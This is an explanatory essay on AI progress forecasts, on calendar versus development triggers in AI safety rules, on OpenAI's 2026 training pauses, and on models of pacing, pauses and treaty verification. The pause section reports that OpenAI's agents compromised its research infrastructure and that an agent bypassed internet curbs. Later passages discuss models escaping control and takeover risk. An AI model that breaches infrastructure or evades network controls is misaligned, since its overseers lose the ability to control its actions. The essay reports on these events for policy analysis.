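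Whitfill and colleagues tested the model by comparing systems within two open model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the methods stay the same and only the compute varies. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the trend flattened a little at the top. When they allowed for that flattening, which rests on a few data points, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

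The projection's baseline is also out of date. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, which is 3.8 doublings short of a month. At one doubling every 131 days, a model would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. Under the projection's assumptions, slower compute growth would hardly delay that milestone, though it would still delay harder ones.

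The largest limitation, which Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge, is their assumption that compute rather than labour limits research. When they added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%. But the model leaves out AI systems that do research, so it cannot show whether they would make up for a shortage of chips.

### Adding AI's contribution to research

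The AI Futures Project includes that contribution in its forecasting model. The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates how much effective compute such a system needs and simulates how fast effective compute will grow. As AI improves, it speeds up research, so later steps take less time.

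The amount of effective compute needed is the hardest part to estimate. The group originally inferred it from time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have. In an update in the summer of 2026, it added two alternatives. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1, which is zero when AI gives no help, doubles at regular intervals:

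doublings needed = log₂((uplift at milestone − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated an uplift of 2 at the time and 20 at the milestone, with a doubling every five months. That is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in spring 2028.

Today's uplift is very uncertain, and the date depends heavily on it. Anthropic's staff survey suggested an uplift of 4, which would cut the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound is 1.04, which would extend it to 45 months. The doubling time is also partly a judgement. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far above Anthropic's trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

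The other alternative measure is revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and the forecasters guess what revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. Because they tie revenue to capability instead of dates, a slowdown in data-centre construction also slows the revenue growth they forecast.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs to all three, and they acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if separate groups had made the estimates.

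The update also fixed an error that made the older model count AI help twice. The older model assumed that AI progress was running at the pace people would achieve alone. Suppose horizons double three times a year while effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year with AI help, but would grow by only 1 without it. The true yield is 2.5 doublings per order of magnitude, but dividing by the human-only growth gives 3. Adding AI help to the projection then produces a forecast of 3.6 doublings a year instead of 3.

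The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the summer update made the group's forecasts slightly earlier still. Kokotajlo's colleagues adjust the model's results to allow for possible mistakes in the model. Brendan Halstead, for example, lowered his modelled chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

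In such a forecast, underestimating the development needed causes a larger error in the date than overestimating it by the same amount. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that its model has compute and human labour growing more slowly further into the future. If the milestone turns out to need an extra tenfold step, that step will take longer in the 2030s than it would have taken in 2027, so even a modest underestimate can make the forecast date much too early.

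The group's forecasts are now conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Its earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, although some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. A forecaster's median under this condition is earlier than the date when they actually expect the milestone, unless they think a deliberate slowdown is very unlikely.

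### Turning a pace into a date

The AI Futures Project also compares reality with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario it published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research. The scenario was not purely a forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote it, says its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder was 2030.

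The group first estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the summer of 2026, it raised the estimate to 70 to 90%. A pace becomes a date as follows:

date = start of scenario + time the scenario takes ÷ pace

The group calculates that a pace of 75% leads to an Automated Coder in mid-2027 and a pace of 60% leads to one in early 2028. Both dates are consistent with the milestone falling about 20 months into the scenario, and the table applies that figure to the other estimates.

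| Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Months after April 2025 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | February 2027 |
| 75% | 27 | Mid-2027 |
| 70% | 29 | September 2027 |
| 65% | 31 | November 2027 |
| 60% | 33 | Early 2028 |

The group changed its method between the two gradings, so the rise from 65% to 70–90% does not show that AI progress sped up. It dropped old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 compute, and it made separate estimates of AI's effect on public and internal software research. The result depends on which metrics the group includes and how it averages them.

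A bigger problem is that the formula applies one pace to the whole scenario, although *AI 2027* speeds up as AI takes over research. AI's speed-up of software research is also far behind most of the other metrics, partly because the group has lowered its estimate of what that speed-up was when the scenario began. If AI is helping researchers less than the scenario assumed, reality will fall further behind as the scenario accelerates, and 75% will be too optimistic. Kokotajlo gave this method little weight and moved his forecast only one month earlier because of it.

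### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Much of the disagreement about dates after 2027 concerns how strongly better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong this feedback has to be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. They multiply three quantities, measured in natural logarithms:

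- The efficiency gained from extra research effort. They estimate this at 1, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year.
- The research effort gained from each extra ECI point. This is the unknown.
- The ECI points gained from extra efficiency. They estimate 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain (one unit in natural logarithms).

If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates; if it is below 1, progress slows down unless staff or compute keeps growing. For progress to accelerate, each point must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive.

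Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. If AI has since made engineers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point multiplied their productivity by the sixteenth root of 4, or about 1.09. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and a gain in engineers' productivity is larger than the resulting gain in research effort. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think each point has become more valuable, so the latest points could be worth considerably more.

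The threshold also depends on the disputed rate of efficiency progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return on research effort rises from 1 to 2.1. With fivefold growth in compute, effective compute then grows 50-fold a year, so the ECI's observed pace of 15 points a year implies only 3.8 points per 2.7-fold gain. Together, these changes give a threshold of about 12%. Changing only the return on research effort would wrongly put it at 7%, below the estimated gain of 9%. With threefold efficiency growth, adjusting the points per 2.7-fold gain in the same way gives a threshold of 18%. The estimated gain is below both the 12% and 18% thresholds, but not by enough to settle the matter.

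Tadepalli reached a less decisive result with a different model. When he drew his inputs at random from ranges based on published estimates, progress became self-sustaining in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He warns that this figure is not the probability that this will happen. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest, so such a forecast depends heavily on its estimate of that rate. His model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which may be one of the main obstacles to self-sustaining progress.

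An acceleration could also start and then fade. If AI removes almost all the compute needed for half of a training process, Amdahl's law limits the total saving to half, and further work on that half achieves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of training than others. They also think AI could improve rapidly at tasks that are easy to check, such as optimising code, without improving as much at broader work. But in a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote that they did not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

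Each cycle of a feedback loop takes time, however strong the feedback is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the generation time, and shows that capability cannot rise to infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into one year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months). If every generation takes at least a month, because people still have to train and test a model, at most 12 fit into a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential if each generation multiplied capability by a larger factor than the last. A forecast that counts generations therefore also needs an estimate of how short a generation can become.

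### More automation without faster progress

In September 2026, Naam argued in *Where's the 'Intelligence Explosion'?* that AI research had become more automated but AI progress had not sped up. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

Both can be right if recursive self-improvement means only that AI contributes to the development of better AI. Automation may only be offsetting a slowdown caused, for instance, by new ideas getting harder to find. If automation rises once and then stays at its new level, progress becomes faster but doesn't keep accelerating.

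Public evidence favours Naam's view of the frontier as a whole. Claude came to lead far more of Anthropic's research during 2026, but the highest ECI score rose only modestly faster than its usual 15 points a year. METR's later estimate is stronger evidence of acceleration inside Anthropic, though Naam attributes much of that acceleration to catching up with competitors.

It will become easier to test whether Anthropic's acceleration was mostly catching up, because Anthropic held the ECI record in November 2026 and had nobody left to catch up with on that index. The record would rise from 174 points to 189 in a year at the usual pace, or to 204 at double that pace. A result near 189 would suggest that the acceleration was mostly catching up, while one near 204 would be hard to explain that way.

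### Different milestones and different speeds

Forecasts stated as dates appear to disagree by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts from its surveys of experts and of forecasters with strong track records ("superforecasters") in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The forecasting platform Metaculus collects forecasts from its users. The table compares both sets with Kokotajlo's median from the spring.

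| Forecaster | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |

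Some of this disagreement is about definitions. On Metaculus, the same community of forecasters puts the stronger milestone about four years after the weaker one. An Automated Coder has to replace software engineers at one company, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone covers lawyers, accountants and every other mainly non-physical occupation. Someone could expect an Automated Coder in 2028 and still expect the broader milestone much later.

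The forecasts also have different conditions. Metaculus and the institute ask when a milestone will actually arrive, so their forecasters have to allow for regulation, pauses and wars. The institute's medians also assume that the milestone arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the median would be later than 2050, because a 50% chance of arrival overall is equivalent to a 62.5% chance given arrival before 2100 (0.5 / 0.8).

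These differences probably do not account for the whole gap. The institute's experts and Metaculus users also seem to expect different speeds of progress, and the institute has suggested, based on recent benchmark results, that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

People can agree about the order of development milestones and still give very different dates for them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar sequence, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then takes on parts of research, and eventually runs whole research projects. But the researchers disagreed about when this would happen and what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading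 AI companies. The sample is small and probably unrepresentative, since 182 people received invitations and ten of the participants came through personal networks.

Field and colleagues avoided some confusion by giving their interview participants a definition of an intelligence explosion, in which AI capabilities grow exponentially and the process eventually needs no human intervention. In their model, Cunningham and colleagues use the same term for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. A researcher who expects steady exponential growth without human help would therefore predict an intelligence explosion under the first definition but not the second. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) surveys the literature on this subject and reports that most terms appear only in the publication that coined them.

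Asking forecasters about a rate removes much of this ambiguity. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. At that pace, the three tenfold steps in the earlier example would take about 10 months instead of 2.6 years. Both groups were forecasting the same rate, so their disagreement did not depend on what counts as general AI.

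## How the choice of measure changes rules, reviews and pauses

People who write rules for AI development, like forecasters, have to choose between calendar time and development milestones. A duty can begin on a set date or when a developer builds something, such as a new model or one that crosses a capability threshold. The choice determines how far AI will have advanced when the duty takes effect and who judges whether it applies.

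### Dates, events and mixed triggers

Laws often use dates. The European Union's AI Act originally gave companies until 2 August 2026 to meet its duties for many high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Company safety policies rely more on events, although many add a calendar limit.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects the wording of twelve company policies and two official texts: California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The table gives some of their triggers for tests and reports as of December 2025.

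| Text | Calendar trigger | Development trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements | Fourfold growth in effective compute |
| Naver | Every three months | A sixfold rise in performance |
| Microsoft | At least every six months | During pre-training, after it and before deployment |
| OpenAI, version 2 | None | Every frontier model planned for release, and internal agents that are substantially more capable |
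| EU Code of Practice | At least every six months for a company's most capable models | Before a model goes on the market, and when the case for its safety no longer holds |
| California | Every three months for risks from internal use, or another reasonable schedule | Before or at the release of a new or substantially changed model |

Anthropic's two triggers for testing, fourfold growth in effective compute and six months of fine-tuning, would have fired at about the same time if effective compute grew 15-fold a year (ln 4 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.51 years). If it grew 15-fold every six months instead, fourfold growth would take three months, and Anthropic would have had to test twice as often. The calendar trigger covered progress that effective compute might miss. Anthropic said it measured fine-tuning in months because it did not yet have a metric for the effects of fine-tuning. Six months of fine-tuning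 could therefore represent very different amounts of progress in different years.

In effect, Naver's policy is a quarterly schedule with an emergency clause for a sixfold rise in performance within three months. If performance means effective compute, that rise requires growth of 6⁴, or about 1,300-fold, a year. At 15-fold a year, it would take eight months. The clause would therefore apply only at about the speed that Anthropic's 2025 policy treated as a dramatic acceleration.

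Anthropic dropped its old trigger when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and it now publishes periodic risk reports. These can become outdated quickly. For example, Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, about two months after the February report.

### What a sixteen-month delay allows

The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the EU has since postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. An amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the duties were due to begin. It delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for others.

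To express the delay as development, divide it by a doubling time:

doublings during the delay = length of delay ÷ doubling time

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the doubling time of the time horizon at roughly four months. At that rate, the delay spans four doublings, or 16-fold growth. If a model had a 12-hour horizon at the old deadline, its successor at the new one would have a 192-hour horizon, or almost five working weeks. The amount of growth depends on the trend used, as the table shows with METR's January estimates.

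| Doubling time | Doublings in 16 months | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 5.5 | 44-fold |
| 4 months | 4 | 16-fold |
| 131 days | 3.7 | 13-fold |
| 197 days | 2.5 | 5.5-fold |

Even the slowest trend implies that companies will apply the rules to much more capable systems than those available in August 2026. But a 16-fold longer horizon does not mean 16 times the harm, because much of the harm from a hiring tool comes from biased or careless decisions, which a simple model can also make. Developers of general-purpose models have also had separate duties under the AI Act since August 2025, so the delay did not leave frontier models unregulated.

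The same conversion applies to the interval between reviews. If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold between annual audits. At the recent pace, developers would set about seven new ECI records in that year.

### The case for each kind of trigger

With a fixed date, companies know how long they have to hire staff, document their systems and arrange outside tests, and a regulator can prove that a report is late without assessing any model. Developers also cannot postpone the date by renaming a product or choosing not to run a test.

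A rule tied to a date does not adjust to what developers do in the meantime. If progress speeds up, it takes effect at a later stage of development than legislators intended, and if progress stalls, companies may pay for reviews of models that have hardly changed. Legislators also need time to correct a badly chosen date. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI and political institutions to creatures that live at very different speeds.

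Reviews triggered by development events follow the risk more closely than reviews on fixed dates. A company that releases three much stronger models in a year has to assess each one, and a company that releases none avoids unnecessary assessments. But the developer usually controls the event and is the first to observe it. It decides when to test a model, which version to test, and whether a change is substantial. OpenAI's policy applies to incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", which should cover a large upgrade released under an old name, but OpenAI has to notice the increase and judge it significant.

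Lawmakers can also find it hard to define an event. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem about a proposed duty to report any "critical safety incident". In 2022 the United States passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later the incidents it covered still had no settled definition.

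Adding a deadline can weaken a rule tied to an event such as a model release. Under the same proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release, but it could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that such a requirement has force only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep pace with every release. If CAISI could complete eight evaluations a year and developers released twelve frontier models, four could ship without a finished evaluation. Faster development would raise that number even if the law stayed the same.

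The start of a rule can also depend on the regulator's readiness instead of AI's capabilities. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed starting the high-risk duties after it had confirmed that technical standards and other support were available, or on the two later dates at the latest. That would have given companies time to comply, but a delay in writing standards would have postponed the duties however fast AI advanced.

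Requiring a review at least every few months, and sooner after a large advance, seems better than relying on the calendar or on events alone. Fixed deadlines let outsiders point out when a review is late, and the event trigger covers sudden progress. The event could also be a speedup in progress, as in Anthropic's and OpenAI's acceleration thresholds, though confirming a speedup takes longer than confirming that a company has released a model.

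### What OpenAI's pause stopped

A pause needs a definition too. A company can stop one training run, all training of one model, all research that uses AI agents, or all improvement in capability, and the press may call any of these a pause.

OpenAI changed the scope of its restrictions several times in 2026. On 20 July, after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Some other research resumed under the new controls. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to testing safety and security improvements. *Path to Astra* adds that OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning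 run on hold until 28 August.

On 7 August, OpenAI moved Astra into more secure research environments because early evidence suggested the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

We can calculate the relative size of the two groups from these percentages. If Astra-class models had 100 units before the change, they lost 59.2. Other models gained 85% of that, or 50.3 units. This was a 17.2% increase, so they must have started with about 293 units.

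| | Before | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 |
| Other models | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |

Astra-class models' share of OpenAI's total computing power fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, but the total fell by only 2%. The restriction looks like a sharp slowdown if measured by work on Astra, but is barely noticeable if measured by total computing power.

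The figures cover only reinforcement learning workloads in one week. The July shutdown had already reduced the allocation to Astra, so 59.2% does not measure the fall from its normal level. Still, the figures are unusually direct evidence that restricted computing power moves elsewhere. OpenAI says this matches what its researchers reported, and it argues that debates about the pace of AI should consider how companies can best use the compute that new controls free up.

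How much the restrictions slowed OpenAI's progress depends on what researchers learned from the other models. If they were testing methods they could later apply to Astra, part of the work was simply done on other models instead. But much of it may have been a poor substitute for work on Astra if the methods behave differently in a larger model. Allocation data is not enough to tell which happened.

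OpenAI's September pause was broader. Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that the pause also covered evaluating OpenAI's most capable models and running them with tools. This restricted their use as research assistants, which a pause in training alone would have allowed.

### Proposals for pacing the frontier

That summer, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) relates such proposals to the aim of Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which is to slow capability gains so that there is an extra year or two for alignment, testing and interpretability (research into what happens inside a model).

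The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given capability level are developed in a country or worldwide. It sets out four options, each of which restricts a different quantity.

| Option | Example | What the rule fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves outside customers | Research compute, at zero |
| Minimum shares | At least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Research compute, at 5% or less |
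| Delay on research models | Researchers may use only AI models that finished training at least nine months ago | The age of the AI helping with research |
| Risk limit | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | Risk per month |

An auditor can check shares of compute more easily than risk, but companies could get around rules based on those shares. A company might serve its model to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data, then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. It would also require them to publish their safety research, because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. A company that hid capability research in its safety budget would then pay the whole cost and share the results with its rivals. However, researchers may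 avoid using the company's best methods in safety experiments if publishing the results would reveal those methods.

The nine-month delay is a calendar rule whose effect grows with the speed of development. When the frontier gains 15 ECI points a year, a nine-month-old model is about 11 points behind, and at double that pace it is about 22 points behind. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage because the rule has the largest effect when AI is accelerating its own development and imposes little burden otherwise.

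The AI Futures Project thinks a risk limit would be the best regime if a government could run it competently. Limiting research to a constant share of compute adds most of its extra time at lower capability levels, but the group wants that time later, when models are more dangerous and could do more useful safety research. Unlike a compute limit, a risk limit would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design. However, a risk limit depends on judgements that companies would lobby to influence and that a government could use to punish a company it disliked.

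A monthly limit also does not limit total risk. If three companies each took a 1% risk of catastrophe every month, the chance of a catastrophe would be 42% over 18 months and 60% over 30. A company could comply by moving more slowly and still create more risk by the end. A limit on total risk would avoid this, but assessors would have to forecast even further ahead.

A rule for one company achieves much less than a rule for all of them, whatever unit it uses. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies racing through the period from an Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. They take 18 months when they race and would take 69 under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. If only one company slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan also notes that the White House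 Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, requires safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. OpenAI argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that no single lab should decide the pace of AI, and that governments need institutions that can monitor how capabilities evolve.

### Risk per month and risk per advance

Slowing down does not reduce every kind of risk. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk, which accrues with the time spent in a dangerous situation, from step risk, which comes from making a transition. For AI, state risk is the danger of having models of a certain capability in use. They could escape control this month or next month, so more months mean more risk. Step risk is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. The two correspond to calendar time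 and development:

total hazard = hazard per month × months + hazard per advance × advances

Hazards are rates that add up, and a total hazard H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). Suppose using AI systems carries a hazard of 0.01 a month, and a developer makes three advances that each carry a hazard of 0.05.

| Case | Months | State hazard | Step hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
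| Full speed | 18 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 28% |
| Half speed | 36 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 40% |
| Half speed, and safety research halves both hazards | 36 | 0.18 | 0.075 | 23% |

Halving the speed of development adds 18 months of state risk. It leaves step risk unchanged because the developer still makes the same three advances. The slowdown lowers total risk only if safety research in the extra time cuts both hazards by more than about 35%. Step risk stops during a complete pause and returns when development resumes.

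Slowing down may reduce step risk directly, since a hurried advance is plausibly more dangerous than a careful one. This would strengthen the case for slowing down. But the benefit comes from using the time to test and understand models, so a developer that simply waits would gain little.

Gan estimates the value of extra time in a scenario built on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not on measurements. In this scenario, the period between the two milestones lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. Each month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan notes that one group of forecasters puts the probability of AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and that median estimates of catastrophic outcomes in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%.

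With compute held constant during a pause, the value of a short one is

hazard avoided per month = learning per month × hazard still ahead − hazard of waiting

At the start of the scenario, the value of a pause is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It is positive because the current model is not very dangerous and most of the hazard lies ahead. The value falls as development proceeds and turns negative after 15.9 months, because a pause then prolongs exposure to a dangerous model and little hazard remains to prevent.

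This appears to contradict the AI Futures Project's wish for extra time late in development. The disagreement is partly about whether safety research on weak models still helps with strong ones. When Gan assumes that half of the knowledge becomes useless by the end of the period and that research becomes three times as productive, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves from the start to month 9.2. If old knowledge keeps its value, the same increase in productivity does not change the best start time.

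### Why compute growth makes a pause cheaper to reverse

The calculation so far does not include the chips that a company installs while it waits. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory's compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. At full speed, the laboratory uses half of its compute for capability research, which is 50 units if it starts with 100.

A laboratory that starts a year late has 400 units. It needs only 50 of them to do the same research, which is 12.5%, or one eighth. Six months further along, the original laboratory would have had 200 units and used 100 for research, while the late one has 800 and again needs 100, or one eighth. The same fraction works at every later stage because both totals grow at the same rate. In general,

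share needed = original share × 2^(−delay ÷ doubling time of compute)

The late laboratory can therefore repeat the original path exactly one year behind, using an eighth of its compute and leaving the rest for other purposes. If compute doubled only once a year, the laboratory would need a quarter.

Gan uses this result to design a policy in which a laboratory does only safety research for a year, then repeats its old development path while putting the spare compute into safety. In his scenario, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 2%, or to 8% if safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Customers would get no service for 30 months and, over five years, would lose 13% of the value of the services they would otherwise have had. Another version starts with 7.5 months of safety research and provides some service during the repeated path. This reduces the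 loss to 4.1%, but the probability of catastrophe is 8% even if safety research is as productive as assumed.

A laboratory that goes back to using half its compute for research would instead move faster than before. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, so at a constant share of compute, research capacity doubles every year. The total capacity needed to finish is proportional to 2^(18/12) − 1, or 1.83. After a 12-month pause at the start, the finishing month T must satisfy

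2^(T/12) − 2^(12/12) = 1.83

which gives T ≈ 23. A one-year pause delays the end by only about five months. Lasting limits on research also have less effect than their size suggests. Gan calculates that halving the research share extends the period from 18 months to 22.1, and his formula also gives the results for the AI Futures Project's minimum shares.

| Policy | Months to the final milestone |
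|---|---|
| Half of compute for capability research | 18 |
| A quarter | 22 |
| One tenth | 28 |
| One twentieth | 33 |
| Twelve-month pause, then half | 23 |

The 70% and 25% minimums leave a share of one twentieth. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the one-tenth row is more realistic. In that row, a fivefold cut in the research share makes the period only a little over 50% longer.

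In this model, the rapid catch-up after a pause can reduce risk even if safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.03 of hazard while the laboratory waits, but removes 0.20 later because the laboratory passes through the more dangerous capability levels faster. The probability of catastrophe falls by almost 5 percentage points. By contrast, compute limits that delay the final milestone by a year lengthen the time spent at each level, which raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing.

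This is one of the model's more fragile results because it depends on the assumption that a given advance is equally risky at any speed. If fast advances are riskier, using a large stock of idle chips all at once after a pause could be the most dangerous part of the policy. The AI Futures Project has the same concern about compute left unused under an international agreement.

In the model, a limit on the research share fixes when each milestone arrives but leaves the risk uncertain, because nobody knows how productive safety research will be. A limit on monthly risk makes the delay uncertain instead. With the limit that Gan chose, the delay is 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government that promises to limit both risk and delay may therefore be unable to keep both promises.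 In the scenario, no policy can meet both limits if productivity is below 0.57 times the assumed value.

### Why an agreed pause leaves less time to respond

A country that paces its own companies has to consider rivals abroad. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan adds a foreign follower that starts six months behind and races throughout. A limit on monthly risk reduces the leader's own probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but raises the global probability from 80% to 97%. A delay on the models used for research reduces the leader's probability to 68% and raises the global one to 87%. Both rules slow the leader mainly at high capability levels, as the AI Futures Project wants, but the follower, which faces no such restraint, can then catch up.

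An agreement in which both countries pause avoids that problem, but the follower could secretly resume development. The leader would then have until the follower catches up to detect the cheating and respond. Because both countries keep installing chips during the pause, this warning time shrinks from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

An agreement that requires inspectors to find violations within a year would therefore be barely adequate on the first day and inadequate later. If the follower cheated after a year and inspectors found out ten months later, the follower would already have overtaken the leader. If the agreement also stopped both countries from adding chips, the warning time in the model would no longer shrink.

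Gan then asks how long such an agreement could last voluntarily. He gives each country a payoff of 1 for racing, 2.5 for cooperating and 3.2 for cheating without a timely discovery. A country caught in time goes back to racing. Cheating therefore gains 2.2 over racing if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, while cooperation gains a certain 1.5. If p is the chance of discovery within the warning time, cheating does not pay when

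(1 − p) × 2.2 ≤ 1.5

so p must be at least 32%. As the warning time shrinks, inspectors have to find violations faster to maintain that chance, and faster monitoring costs more. In the example, neither country is willing to pay for it once the warning time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

| Change to the scenario | Last month in which countries would choose to cooperate |
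|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower verifiably does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

These dates illustrate the argument and do not forecast how long a treaty would last. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence for their size. A 32% chance of discovery would also leave a cheat with a 68% chance of success, which many governments would find unacceptable. The game assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive, but in the underlying scenario the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the final milestone first. When Gan replaces the game's milder risks with the scenario's, the leader at first prefers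 to keep waiting even after discovering a violation, because a race would be so dangerous. Under those risks, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

The direction of the effect is more believable than the dates, because it depends only on countries continuing to add chips while the capability gap stays fixed. The AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the United States and China includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. That is longer than any pause in the table, so such a plan would probably need cheaper monitoring, limits on new chips, or inspections that become stricter over time.

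Inspectors would also need something they can measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how one country could check that another is not using known data centres for large training runs. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they had access. To check what the chips are doing, they could compare a record of all computing jobs with the number of chip-hours available and rerun a sample of the jobs. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips so that the groups could still run models for users but not efficiently train a large model together. Most of the methods in the paper need years of development.

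The paper uses a limit on pre-training compute as its example because pre-training compute is a rough proxy for risk and comparatively easy to define. It acknowledges that future agreements may also need to cover post-training and the running of models. Recent progress makes broader coverage more pressing, since an agreement that banned only larger pre-training runs would probably have allowed both GPT-5 and GLM-5.3.
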